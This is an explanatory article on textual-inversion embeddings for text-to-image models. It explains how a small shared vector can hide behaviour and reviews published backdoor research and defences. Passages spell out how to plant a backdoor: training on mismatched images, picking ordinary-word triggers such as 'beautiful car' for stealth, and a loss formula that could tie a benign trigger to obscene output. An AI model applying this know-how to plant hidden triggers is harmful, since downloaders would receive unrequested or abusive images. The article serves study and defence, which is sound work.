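# Malicious textual-inversion embeddings: how a shared pseudo-word can hide behaviour, and what publishers can do

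## What is a textual-inversion embedding, and why can its user not read it?

Textual inversion adds a word to the vocabulary of a text-to-image model, which turns a written description (a prompt) into a picture. Someone collects a handful of images of one object, person or style and runs an optimisation on them to produce a short list of numbers, the embedding, which represents what the images have in common. They pair the embedding with a made-up word, the pseudo-word, usually written S*. Once the embedding is in the model's dictionary, the prompt "a photograph of S* on the beach" produces a picture of the object in the images on a beach. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method.

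An embedding takes up a few kilobytes, so people readily share them on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Anyone can load one into a compatible base model, such as a version of Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of openly available image generators. The person who trains and publishes an embedding is its creator, and the person who installs it and writes prompts with it is the downloader. The downloader receives a column of numbers and whatever description the creator wrote, and cannot check the description directly by reading the numbers.

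### From prompt to picture

Gal and colleagues worked with a latent diffusion model, a design published in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) and also used by Stable Diffusion. A tokeniser splits a prompt such as "an oil painting of a teapot" into words or pieces of words and replaces each piece with its index in a fixed dictionary. Each index selects one row of a lookup table, and that row is the vector for that piece, made up of 1,280 numbers in this model. The model handles 77 positions at a time, so the prompt becomes a grid of 77 rows and 1,280 columns. The model adds a second vector to each row to mark its position in the prompt.

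Before the text encoder runs, the row for "painting" is the same in every sentence, apart from the position mark. The encoder has 32 layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention adds a weighted blend of all the rows to each row, and then a small network transforms each row separately. The output grid has the same shape as the input grid, but each row now also depends on the other words in the sentence. The row for "painting" therefore has different numbers when the word appears next to "oil" and "teapot" than when it appears next to "the fence".

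The picture starts as random noise. To save computation, the model works on a compressed image, a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. That is 4,096 numbers instead of the 196,608 in a 256 by 256 pixel colour picture. A denoising network estimates the noise in the grid, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat. Gal and colleagues used 50 rounds in their tests. The text enters through a step called cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Each cell of the image grid supplies a query (a row of Q), and each row of the encoded text supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The products of queries and keys measure how well they match, d is the length of these vectors, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each cell therefore takes in a mixture of the text rows, weighted towards those that match it best. After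 the last round, a decoder expands the grid into the finished picture.

### What the training changes

Textual inversion intervenes at the lookup table. It adds one row, for S*, and searches for the numbers to put there. Gal and colleagues define the search by this formula:

v* = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y(v)))‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the candidate vector for the new row, and v* is the final one. "argmin" means the value of v that makes the expression after it as small as possible.
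- z is one of the theme images (the pictures of the thing to learn) in compressed form. The time step t, which the program draws at random, fixes an amount of noise, and z_t is the image with that much noise in it.
- ε is the noise that the program really added, and ε_θ is the denoising network's estimate of it. The θ stands for the network's weights.
- y(v) is a caption containing S*, with v in the slot for that word. The text encoder is c, so c(y(v)) is the encoded caption that guides the denoising.
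- ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between the real and the estimated noise, and E averages them over images, captions, noise and time steps.

The program takes a theme image, adds noise, and pairs it with a bland caption from a fixed list, such as "a photo of a S*" or "a close-up photo of the S*". The denoising network estimates the noise. The program then calculates which way to move each number in v to reduce the error in that estimate, and adjusts v slightly in that direction. The error signal passes back through the denoising network and the text encoder to reach v, but only v changes. The model that Gal and colleagues used has 1.4 billion parameters, and training a single-vector embedding for it adjusts 1,280 numbers.

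Their recipe needs three to five images. It starts from the vector of a plain word such as "cat" or "sculpture" and runs for 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two graphics cards. Training has since become faster. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, trained their own variant with a larger base model in about seven minutes per subject on a single card.

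The formula measures only how well bland captions reproduce the theme images. It has no term for prompts that combine S* with phrases such as "on fire" or "in a courtroom", and none that keeps v close to an existing word. In an honest embedding, the behaviour of S* in such prompts is a by-product of training. But a creator can add terms that make the pseudo-word behave differently when certain other words are present.

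### Sizes, and why an embedding fits only one family of models

A new row must be as wide as the table it joins, and that width depends on the text encoder. *THEMIS*, a 2025 security conference paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, gives a width of 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,024 for version 2.1. Their successor, Stable Diffusion XL, described in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), runs two text encoders side by side and joins their outputs, so an embedding for it needs a vector for each encoder. Each number takes four bytes in ordinary precision.

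| Base model | Text encoder | Numbers per pseudo-word vector | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model used by Gal and colleagues | BERT | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | 768 | 3,072 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 768 + 1,280 | 8,192 |

File sizes on Hugging Face fit this arithmetic. GGPENG's *StyleDiffusion / model /learned_embeds.safetensors* is 3.18 kilobytes, enough for one vector of 768 numbers and about a hundred bytes of labelling. briannlongzhao's *25 / learned_embeds.safetensors* is 4.21 kilobytes, the right size for one vector of 1,024 numbers. Some creators train several vectors for one pseudo-word. PQlet's *textual-inversion-v1-vec3 / learned_embeds.safetensors* is 9.33 kilobytes, which matches three vectors of 768 numbers. Wu and colleagues put an embedding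 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at around 30 kilobytes, or about ten vectors.

Wu and colleagues report that a whole model customised with DreamBooth, a method that adjusts the model's own weights to fit a few images, takes up more than 5 gigabytes. That is over 150,000 times the size they give for an embedding.

The LoRA (low-rank adaptation), now the most common way to share a customised image model, sits between the two. A LoRA file holds corrections to the base model's weights. Packt's *Using Textual Inversion*, a chapter in a programming book, locates these corrections in the text encoder and in the attention layers of the denoising network. An embedding, by contrast, changes no model weights, according to *Textual Inversion*, the manual of a training tool. A LoRA saves space by storing each correction as the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 768 by 768, which has 589,824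 entries, a LoRA of rank 8 stores 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 numbers. That is sixteen times as many as a Stable Diffusion 1.5 vector contains, and a LoRA usually corrects dozens of matrices or more, so the files commonly range from a few megabytes to a few hundred.

The difference affects safety as well as disk space. An active LoRA changes the weights used to process every prompt, whereas an embedding has no effect until its pseudo-word appears. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* that a malicious embedding cannot influence the picture if the prompt lacks this word, because the new vector never enters the encoder.

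An embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 will not load properly into version 2.1, because it is a row of 768 numbers and version 2.1's table is 1,024 wide. Even if the widths matched, the embedding would not work, because each text encoder learns its own arrangement of words during training, and a position that means "teapot" in one may mean nothing in another. An embedding can also work in other models from the same family. Gal and colleagues loaded their pseudo-words, unchanged, into an image-editing system that other researchers had built on the same base model. A creator therefore knows which family of models an embedding will run on, but cannot control which model in that family a downloader uses, or whether that copy has a safety filter.

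### Fidelity against editability

A useful pseudo-word must reproduce the concept and combine with other words. Gal and colleagues measured both with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space so that a program can score how similar they are. To measure fidelity, they generated 64 images per concept from "A photo of S*" and compared them with the theme images. To measure editability, they used prompts that changed the background or style, or put the object in a scene ("Elmo holding a S*"), and compared the images with the prompt's text, leaving out S*.

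One vector scored about as well on fidelity as a random draw from the theme images. Two or three vectors brought no clear gain and made the concept considerably harder to edit. Across all the variants, vectors that stayed close to real words combined well with the rest of the prompt but lost detail, while vectors far from real words captured more detail but responded poorly to editing. A creator can adjust this trade-off by changing the learning rate, the size of each training step. In tests on one sculpture with between one and 25 training images, about five worked best, and larger sets pushed the vector further from real words. A user study with 1,200 responses showed the same trade-off between detail and ease of editing.

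I would not rely too heavily on the fidelity scores, and neither do Gal and colleagues, who point out that CLIP is not very sensitive to shape.

The method also tends to capture the gist of an object but miss its exact shape, and it has difficulty placing two learned concepts side by side. The trade-off is better supported, since human raters and CLIP agree on it. It also affects whether anyone can read an embedding, because a creator who wants a good likeness has a reason to let the vector move away from those of existing words.

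### Why the numbers have no plain reading

The obvious way to read an unknown vector is to look up the dictionary words nearest to it, but this can fail when nearness means straight-line distance, because meaning in a text encoder's dictionary lies mostly in a vector's direction. Kim and colleagues show this with an ordinary word, "apple". By straight-line distance, its nearest neighbours in their test were an invisible formatting character and fragments such as "altrin" and "samanthaprabhu". When they compared only the vectors' directions and ignored their lengths, the neighbours were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg".

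Searching for the dictionary word closest in distance does not work for learned vectors. Kim and colleagues found that textual inversion often produces vectors with a length above 20, against about 0.4 for dictionary words. If a vector has length 20 and every word has length 0.4, every word lies between 19.6 and 20.4 away from it, so the nearest word is hardly nearer than the farthest. Direction gives a better clue, but training disturbs that too. In their example, the learned vector for a particular cat had turned away from "cat" and "kitten". Comparing directions may therefore give an inspector a hint of the subject, but the hint can be misleading.

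Shrinking the vector back to normal length does not make it work like an ordinary word either. When Kim and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion XL, the prompt-matching score rose from 0.292 to 0.466, but similarity to the subject fell from 0.561 to 0.243, so part of what the vector encoded evidently depended on its length.

Even a perfect lookup would describe only the input to the text encoder. The encoder mixes v with the other words in the prompt, and the denoising network receives the resulting rows rather than v itself. Those rows differ from prompt to prompt, so a vector that looks harmless beside "a photo of" can have a quite different effect beside another phrase, and the 768 numbers don't identify those phrases. The file need not contain the theme images, the training captions or any record of the formula the creator used, and the 3.18-kilobyte example above would have no room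 for them.

Long vectors also mix badly with the rest of the prompt. Each layer of the encoder adds a correction of limited size, which barely turns a very long vector. Kim and colleagues measured an average turn of 21 degrees per layer for ordinary textual-inversion vectors and 34 degrees for vectors held to normal length. The position mark gets lost as well. A small classifier that could tell the position of any normal word with 100% accuracy dropped to nearly zero on the learned ones. As a result, details in the prompt can be missing from the picture. A prompt for a painting of a learned dog in a Santa hat, for example, may produce the dog without the hat. The cause may be only an overlong vector, so a downloader cannot take the missing hat as a sign of tampering.

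### Backdoors, and two kinds of dishonesty

This kind of tampering is called a backdoor, meaning behaviour that somebody has deliberately trained in and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the trigger is the phrase "beautiful car", and a prompt that contains it produces a Chow Chow dog. Without the phrase, the model's pictures look normal, so ordinary use does not expose the backdoor. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds in its entry for *backdoor poisoning attack* that an adversary selects the behaviour. That condition is too narrow for embeddings, because the person who plants the backdoor may be trying to prevent harm.

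Huang and colleagues describe a dishonest creator who controls all of the training and publishes the result on an open platform, but does not know what prompts his victims will write. He wants a chosen trigger to produce content they did not ask for, such as sexual material or the face of a specific politician. Textual inversion suits him because it needs only a few images, or even one, and minutes of computing. In Huang and colleagues' account he publishes a poisoned model, but with textual inversion the poisoned part is just the added vector, which he can share by itself. The victim is the downloader, who needs a way to find out what the file does before relying on it.

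Wu and colleagues consider the opposite case, an honest creator and a dishonest downloader. Their example is an embedding of Intempo, a building in Spain that the base model cannot draw unaided. Someone who downloads it can type "a photo of a S* on fire" and get a convincing picture for a false news story. An embedding of a person could be used the same way to make fake nudes. The downloader runs the base model on his own machine, with no moderator, and can choose a copy without filters. The creator cannot see or block his prompts, so any restriction has to be built into the embedding before it is published. Wu and colleagues propose planting a protective backdoor, in which forbidden words are the triggers and make the model produce a harmless picture.

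Their case depends on the downloader being unable to train a clean embedding of the same subject, because he lacks the images or the skill. That is plausible if the subject is a private person with few photographs online, but much less plausible if it is a famous building, since pictures of it are easy to find and the training now takes minutes.

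## How can a pseudo-word carry behaviour its user did not ask for?

An embedding's name doesn't affect the pictures it produces. *Textual Inversion*, a help page for the popular Stable Diffusion program AUTOMATIC1111, gives the example of an embedding called "zzzz1234". Its vector starts out as a copy of the vector for "tree", so before training, the prompt "a zzzz1234 by monet" gives the same pictures as "a tree by monet". The program uses the name only to look up the vector. A creator can put any vector behind any name, and a dishonest creator can exploit that in three ways.

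One way is through a false label. The creator describes the embedding as a teapot, for example, but has trained it on something else, so the model draws that other thing whenever a prompt includes the pseudo-word. Huang and colleagues tested this method and found that it works almost every time.

A pseudo-word can also produce the teapot as described but add something the user did not request, such as a company's logo on the side or a second object behind it. The evidence for this is weaker. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of backdoors in image generators, made models draw three dogs, or a dog and a zebra, when the user had asked for a dog and the prompt contained a trigger. They altered the weights of whole models, and they show sample pictures without a success rate. That an embedding could do the same is an inference from how training works. Training favours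 anything in the vector that helps to reproduce the theme images, so if a logo appears on every teapot, the vector may well encode the logo too. An honest creator can cause the same problem by accident, by training on photographs that all carry a shop's watermark.

The last form is conditional behaviour, where the pseudo-word produces the teapot in most prompts and something quite different when a particular second word is present. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023), an early version of *THEMIS*, shows that a single vector can do this, although it uses the technique for protection. This form is the hardest to notice because a downloader who never types the second word gets exactly what the creator described.

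### Training on mismatched pictures

In ordinary use, the theme images match the caption. For example, pictures of one dog go with "a photo of a [V] dog", where [V] is a made-up word like S*. Huang and colleagues kept the procedure and changed only the pictures. In their illustration, "[V] dog" is paired with photographs of a pink backpack, and the finished model draws the backpack for "[V] dog". This needs no new mathematics, because training minimises the error on whatever images the creator supplies and never compares those images with the name.

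Huang and colleagues tried two ways of attaching pictures of a backpack to a phrase such as "[V] dog". Their nouveau-token backdoor uses textual inversion, which treats the whole phrase as one new dictionary entry. The entry's vector has no earlier meaning, so training can move it to wherever the frozen model draws backpacks. Their legacy-token backdoor uses DreamBooth, which adds no entry. It splits "[V]" into the existing pieces "[", "V" and "]", leaves their vectors unchanged, and retrains the denoising network to respond to the combination. But the network already draws dogs for "dog", and the training is also supposed to preserve that. Because these aims conflict, the retrained network sometimes draws the backpack and sometimes an ordinary dog.

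Each backdoor used four to six pictures of one object. Textual inversion ran for 2,000 steps and DreamBooth for 300, on a single graphics card. Each test generated 100 images, and CLIP classified each image by whether it looked more like the thing in the name or the thing in the training pictures. The success rate is the share of images classified as more like the thing in the training pictures.

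Five objects (a backpack, a can, a clock, a berry bowl and a dog) were each hidden behind two phrases, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge". With textual inversion, the attack succeeded in 99% or 100% of images for each of the ten combinations. With DreamBooth, the success rate averaged 87% and ranged from 44%, for the berry bowl behind "[V] car", to 100%.

In a second experiment, each training set had six images. Between one and six of them showed a particular dog, and the rest matched the name. For "[V] car", for example, the rest were images of cars that the unmodified model had generated.

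| Dog pictures out of six | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, "[V] car" | 1% | 1% | 75% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | 0% | 2% | 49% | 77% | 99% | 100% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 77% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 0% | 1% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One or two stray pictures in a set of six barely changed the outcome, but with textual inversion, three produced the dog in half to three-quarters of images. An honest creator who leaves one wrong photograph in the folder is therefore unlikely to publish a false label by accident. A dishonest creator gains little from a mixture, because an embedding that produces a dog half the time is easy to catch. These numbers can miss partial changes, because CLIP could only classify each image as "car" or "dog", and a car with a patch of fur would have counted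 as a car.

When Huang and colleagues trained the bare word "[V]" on a particular can, "[V]" and "[V] can" both produced it, but "[V] car" blended the two, producing cars with a texture like the can's. They consider this a weakness because it could expose the attacker. Training a longer phrase avoided the problem. After they trained "[V] dog" on the can, "[V] can" did not produce that can, and "dog" and "can" alone produced ordinary dogs and cans. A phrase made entirely of familiar words, "beautiful car", also worked, and they recommend it as the stealthiest choice because the user sees no odd characters in the prompt.

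"Beautiful car" is a misleading two-word name for a single vector that always produces the dog. The program stores that vector under the whole phrase, so this is not conditional behaviour in which "beautiful" changes the meaning of "car". Whether a downloader would ever trigger it therefore depends on how their software matches names to prompts.

### Side effects on ordinary prompts

A backdoor that spoiled other pictures would soon attract attention. Huang and colleagues tested for this using ten models with textual-inversion backdoors, ten with DreamBooth backdoors and one clean model. They prompted each model for "a photo of" seven everyday things and generated 100 images of each. CLIP recognised the right thing in 94% to 100% of the clean model's images, depending on the thing. The models with textual-inversion backdoors averaged 99% or 100% for each thing, while the averages for the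 DreamBooth models ranged from 6% for fridges to 54% for cans and dogs.

They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike statistically. For backpacks, the distance was 10.58 between two batches from the clean model, 10.26 on average with textual-inversion backdoors, and 72.40 with DreamBooth.

The good result for textual inversion was almost inevitable, because the prompt "a photo of a clock" doesn't use the new embedding row. The bad result for DreamBooth is more informative, because DreamBooth had changed the shared weights.

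In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) report that changing the text encoder also affects some prompts that don't contain the trigger. They studied RickRolling, an attack that retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder so that an odd character in the prompt, the trigger, switches on a chosen style. When the hidden style was black-and-white photography, the altered model often drew the cat in colour if asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger.

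Chen and Zhu measured the damage by running the same prompts through the clean encoder and the altered one and calculating one minus the cosine between the two outputs, which is zero if they point in the same direction. On average, 120 prompts that named related styles shifted more than 120 neutral ones: 9.4 times as much when the hidden target was black-and-white, 3.2 times when it was a blurry style and 1.5 times when it was a dog. Their explanation is that the attacker's training pulls triggered prompts towards the target and holds ordinary prompts in place, so most of the distortion affects the prompts closest to the target. Earlier tests did not detect this because they averaged over large sets of general captions, few of which are close to the target.

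An embedding that only adds a row to the embedding table does not affect other words, so a downloader can find evidence of malicious behaviour only by testing prompts that contain the pseudo-word.

### A second test with fuller prompts

The success rates of 99% and 100% were measured on prompts such as "A photo of a [V] car", which are close to the bland captions that textual inversion trains on. People write longer prompts. Huang and colleagues also report a 99.3% success rate for their attack, against 69.4% for BadT2I, an older method by Zhai and colleagues that retrains the model on hundreds of examples. The 69.4% figure dates from 2023, and Huang and colleagues don't describe a test common to both methods.

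Lin and colleagues ran both attacks and several others through the same test, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions. Each attack was meant to replace a dog with a cat. An image classifier and OpenAI's GPT-4o each scored the attacks. GPT-4o also answered yes-or-no questions about everything else in the caption, to check how much of it still appeared in the image.

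| Attack | What the attacker changes | Success (classifier) | Success (GPT-4o) | Rest of the caption kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | Text encoder | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Textual inversion | One new vector | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| DreamBooth | Denoising network | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| EvilEdit | Denoising network | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% |

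Lin and colleagues ranked Huang and colleagues' two methods in the same order, with textual inversion clearly ahead of DreamBooth, and BadT2I did worse than both. But textual inversion's success rate was no longer close to perfect, and RickRolling did better. Lin and colleagues also confirmed that textual inversion hardly affects images from ordinary prompts. It scored 0.0055 on a scale of perceived difference where zero means identical images, while the other attacks scored between 0.17 and 0.59. It needed six images and about 39 minutes, compared with 500 images and nearly four hours for BadT2I.

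The last column of the table matters most to a downloader. When the textual-inversion attack was active, only 30% of the other details in the caption appeared in the picture. A user who described a dog asleep on a red sofa might get the cat without the sofa, which is easy to notice. The cause may be the overlong vectors that Kim and colleagues found in benign embeddings too, although Lin and colleagues did not test that.

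### From a whole model to a single file

In the attack Huang and colleagues describe, the attacker publishes a complete model, and some people do share whole components. *Callemxl*, a Hugging Face repository, offers a text encoder in which the creator has written new visual concepts into the rows for rare Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The creator discloses this and chose those characters so that nobody would type one by accident. A dishonest creator could choose common words and not disclose the change.

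Hidden behaviour is easier to guard against when the user installs the embedding as a separate file. Unless that file also contains malicious code, the embedding affects only prompts that contain its name, unlike a poisoned LoRA. The user also knows which word is new, because they added it. This removes the main difficulty that Huang and colleagues see in defending against their attack. They suggest testing the new words in a model's dictionary, but expect the victim to be unable to pick them out from tens of thousands of others.

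That worry seems overstated even for some whole models. New entries added to the standard dictionary of Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder have index numbers of 49,408 or above, according to *Textual Inversion*, the manual of a training tool, so an inspector could list them in seconds. This check would fail for a component like *Callemxl*, whose creator overwrote existing rows and added none.

A plain false label also works poorly against someone who chose the embedding himself. If an embedding described as a car produces a dog, he deletes the file. Because the attack succeeds almost every time, the first picture usually reveals the deception. A creator could still use a false label to shock people, or to substitute something few downloaders could tell from the real thing, such as a stranger's face for that of a little-known person.

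Some embeddings have no recognisable subject. The AUTOMATIC1111 help page mentions EasyNegative, which its creator trained on pictures that somebody considered poor. Users put it in the negative prompt, which lists what the picture should avoid. They see only pictures that the model has steered away from the embedding's concept, so they have no obvious way to notice if the vector encodes something other than bad drawing. Such an embedding could steer pictures away from dark skin or grey hair, for example, and users would see only a slight change in the mix of faces. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested embeddings in negative prompts.

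### When the name is an ordinary word

The "beautiful car" attack can affect the user of a separate embedding only if their program reacts to those words in a normal sentence, which some common programs do and others don't.

AUTOMATIC1111 takes an embedding's name from its file. According to *Textual Inversion*, the user copies the file into a folder and types its name in the prompt, without restarting the program. The feature list in *Merge branch 'master' into ScuNET*, a copy of a code change, lets users have any number of embeddings and "use any names you like for them". In *Refactor EmbeddingDatabase.register_embedding() to allow unregistering*, klimaleksus revised the code that registers names. That code splits the name with the same tokeniser that splits prompts and looks up the first piece. When the user submits a prompt, the program goes through its pieces in order and, wherever it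 finds a registered name, inserts the embedding's vectors instead of the usual ones.

With this design, the file's name can be an ordinary word. A file called "car" would replace the word "car" in every prompt with its own embedding, and one called "beautiful car" would do the same to that phrase, just as in Huang and colleagues' attack. The program keeps loading the file as long as it stays in the folder, so it may still affect prompts after the downloader has forgotten it. Unlike the victim of a doctored model, though, he can see the name in the folder.

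Some guidance discourages such names. The training tool's manual requires a name that is not already in the dictionary. The rule applies only to the person training the embedding, who can rename the file afterwards. A phrase such as "beautiful car" may not break the rule, because the dictionary holds single words and fragments. Stable Diffusion Art's *How to use embeddings in Stable Diffusion*, a guide for beginners, tells downloaders to rename the file to something "that does not exist in the model" and suggests marc_allante. This is good advice, but AUTOMATIC1111 runs just as well without the change.

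ComfyUI, another popular program, avoids the problem by requiring a prefix, so its users can hardly call up an embedding by accident. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI STextual Inversion Embeddings Examples* gives the prompt "red embedding:cat", which will probably produce a red version of whatever the file named "cat" encodes. Without the prefix, the word "cat" keeps its usual vector.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library, lets people who download an embedding replace the name its creator chose. The library's *Textual Inversion* page describes the setting for this, and a command that removes an embedding from both the tokeniser and the text encoder. A developer who gives every downloaded file a new, meaningless name can be fairly sure that no user will type it by accident.

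Renaming the file this way protects only against accidental activation. The vector stays the same, so a mislabelled embedding still produces the wrong thing, and one that adds unrequested content still adds it. Conditional behaviour also remains, because its trigger is a second word elsewhere in the prompt, and the downloader doesn't know which word to avoid.

### What a frozen base model can draw

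Since the base model stays frozen, a vector can only call up pictures the model can already make, which limits all three forms of hidden behaviour. Huang and colleagues describe the attack as finding where the target lies in the model's existing range of images and binding the trigger to that place.

The AUTOMATIC1111 help page gives the example of a model that has seen only apples. If someone uses about twenty photographs of bananas to teach it the word "banana", it will at best draw long, yellow apples. With more than a thousand photographs, the result could come closer to a banana, though the page questions whether that is worth the effort.

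This limit is loose, because a model can often draw a thing that it has no word for. The base model in Wu and colleagues' example could not draw the Intempo building from its name, but it could draw towers, glass and concrete, and with a learned vector it combined them correctly. Similarly, a model trained on millions of portraits can produce a good likeness of someone who appears in none of them. Since the general-purpose versions of Stable Diffusion can draw people, weapons and national flags, the limit rules out very little of what a malicious creator would want.

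Removing a concept from a base model does not reliably stop a learned vector from recalling it, so creators and sites should not count on a cleaned-up model either. This fits *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), which found that common removal methods suppress concepts without deleting them. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) therefore includes learned embeddings when it tests these methods.

An embedding's effect also depends on which model the downloader uses. The AUTOMATIC1111 page shows an embedding of a cartoon character trained on an anime version of Stable Diffusion. It worked well there but less well in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though the file loaded without trouble. Hidden behaviour presumably weakens in the same way. If so, a malicious embedding may look harmless in the model used to test it and work as its creator planned in another, so a clean result applies only to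 the model tested.

### When someone has tampered with the training photographs

An honest creator can also publish a bad embedding because someone else has altered the training images. The alteration is usually a pattern of pixel changes, too small to see, that makes the images hard for a model to learn from. The people who add these patterns are often artists and photographers trying to stop others from copying their work, so the tampering may be legitimate. A creator who collects pictures from the web can pick up altered images without knowing it.

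Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied how the damage gets into the vector. To see which parts of an image a word affects, they replaced that word's vector with a random one from the dictionary and mapped where the denoising network's estimate changed. The map for the pseudo-word showed the object clearly after training on clean photographs, but after training on altered ones it was noisy and spread far beyond the object, especially at low and middle time steps (0 to about 600 out of 1,000).

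The reason lies in how training adds noise. At time step t the noisy image is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where z is the compressed photograph, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 at the first time step to 0 at the last. At the start, z_t is the clean photograph and contains no trace of the noise that the network has to estimate. Its best guess is zero whatever the caption, so the vector learns nothing. At the end z_t is pure noise, and the network only has to repeat its input. The error is close to zero, and again the vector learns nothing. The useful error signal comes from the time steps between, mostly the lower ones. Anyone who designs a pixel pattern to maximise the training error relies on the same signal, so the pattern does its damage at the same time steps.

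The damage spreads across the picture because designers usually keep the pattern invisible by capping the change to any single pixel. Under such a cap, they get the greatest effect by changing nearly every pixel almost as far as allowed. Styborski and colleagues found that training on clean photographs reduced the error mainly inside the object. With altered photographs, the error fell by the same proportion in the object and the background, which means that the vector was learning the background pattern as well as the object.

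Their remedy, Safe-Zone Training, has three steps. The creator first compresses the photographs heavily as JPEG files, at quality 25, which breaks up most of the fine pattern. He then restricts training to time steps of 500 and above. Finally he counts only the error in and just around the object. In the notation of textual inversion, the last two steps change the formula to

v* = argmin_v E ‖(ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y(v)))) ⊙ M‖², with t between 500 and 1,000

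where M is a mask with the value 1 over the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. Styborski and colleagues drew the masks with an automatic segmentation program and widened them by 16 pixels, to keep a little of the surroundings.

Safe-Zone Training was tested on 101 concepts and six kinds of pixel pattern, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. The score was the similarity between the generated images and clean versions of the training photographs, as measured by DINOv2, a model that compares images by their content. Ordinary textual inversion scored 0.46 on clean photographs and an average of 0.21 on altered ones. Safe-Zone Training brought the average on altered photographs back to 0.46. JPEG compression alone reached 0.37, the mask alone 0.36, and the two together 0.45, so omitting the restriction on time steps lowers the score very little. Three earlier defences scored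 between 0.19 and 0.26. With the mask, however, the object tends to dominate the picture and crowd out the rest of the prompt.

The procedure works equally well whether a vandal or the owner added the pattern, so it also helps someone who wants to copy an artist's protected pictures. It does nothing against the mismatched pictures in Huang and colleagues' attack. A clean photograph of a dog still shows a dog after compression and masking, and training on it will tie the pseudo-word to dogs whatever the caption says. An honest creator can find such mismatches by looking through the training folder, but someone who downloads the embedding usually doesn't have the training pictures.

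## How does a creator train a blacklist into an embedding?

A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can refuse prompts containing "naked", steer the denoising away from unsafe content, check each finished picture before sending it, or retrain the model not to draw unwanted content. These measures don't restrict someone who downloads an embedding and uses it with an unrestricted base model at home, so Wu and colleagues put the restriction in the embedding itself. Their method, THEMIS, trains the embedding to contain a protective backdoor triggered by words on the creator's blacklist.

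Wu and colleagues assume the creator knows which base model the downloader will use, because sharing sites such as Civitai list the matching model beside each embedding.

The protected embedding should reproduce its subject about as well as an ordinary one and still combine with harmless words. The block should work wherever the blacklisted word appears in the prompt, and it should keep working if the downloader tries to alter the file.

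### Two terms in one formula

Ordinary textual inversion looks for the vector that best helps the model to reproduce the theme images. THEMIS adds a second goal to the same search:

v* = argmin_v E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y(v)))‖² + λ · Σᵢ E‖ε − ε_θ(zᵢ_t, t, c(y(v) ⊕ wᵢ))‖²

The first term is the formula for ordinary textual inversion, unchanged. The new symbols in the second term have these meanings:

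- wᵢ is a word on the blacklist, and Σᵢ adds up the errors for all N of them.
- y(v) ⊕ wᵢ is a caption that contains both S* and the blacklisted word, such as "a photo of a burning S*".
- zᵢ_t is the target image for that word, in compressed form and with noise added. It shows something unrelated to the theme, such as a teapot.
- λ is a number that sets how much the second term counts.

The first part, which Wu and colleagues call the utility term, pairs plain captions with the theme images. The second, which they call the backdoor term, pairs captions that contain a blacklisted word with the target images.

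The two kinds of caption can differ by only one word, which already has a fixed vector in the dictionary. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* points out that the vector for "burning" contains no information about either the theme or the target. So v must supply everything the model needs to draw both the tower and the teapot, and "burning" only determines which one appears. The word can affect the image this way because the text encoder mixes the words of a prompt before the denoising network receives them.

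The formula does not require the target image to be harmless. A dishonest creator could use "birthday" as the trigger and an obscene picture as the target, and the training would run the same way.

The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Both act on the same vector, so a change that improves the teapot may spoil the tower. With λ at zero, the formula is ordinary textual inversion and the blacklist has no effect. With a very large λ, training optimizes almost entirely for the target images and the likeness suffers. A longer blacklist also strengthens the backdoor term, because the formula sums the errors for all the words instead of averaging them. If a creator goes from one word to ten without changing λ, the backdoor term counts for roughly ten times as much.

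A longer blacklist also slows training. For every theme image, the program runs the denoising network once more for each blacklisted word, so ten words require eleven runs instead of one. Wu and colleagues put the total training time for ten words at about 5.5 times that of ordinary textual inversion, which is less than the number of runs would suggest, but they don't break the figure down. At that rate, the original two-hour recipe would take about eleven hours.

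### The cheaper algorithm

The theme images have to come out well, but the teapot images produced for blacklisted words can have flaws. Wu and colleagues use this to save time, with two shortcuts. The first keeps the formula but includes only a random selection of the blacklisted words each time, which they found more suitable for Stable Diffusion. The second randomly chooses whether each training example will teach the theme or the blacklist, which avoids calculating the whole sum. It worked better on the latent diffusion model.

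The second shortcut works as follows:

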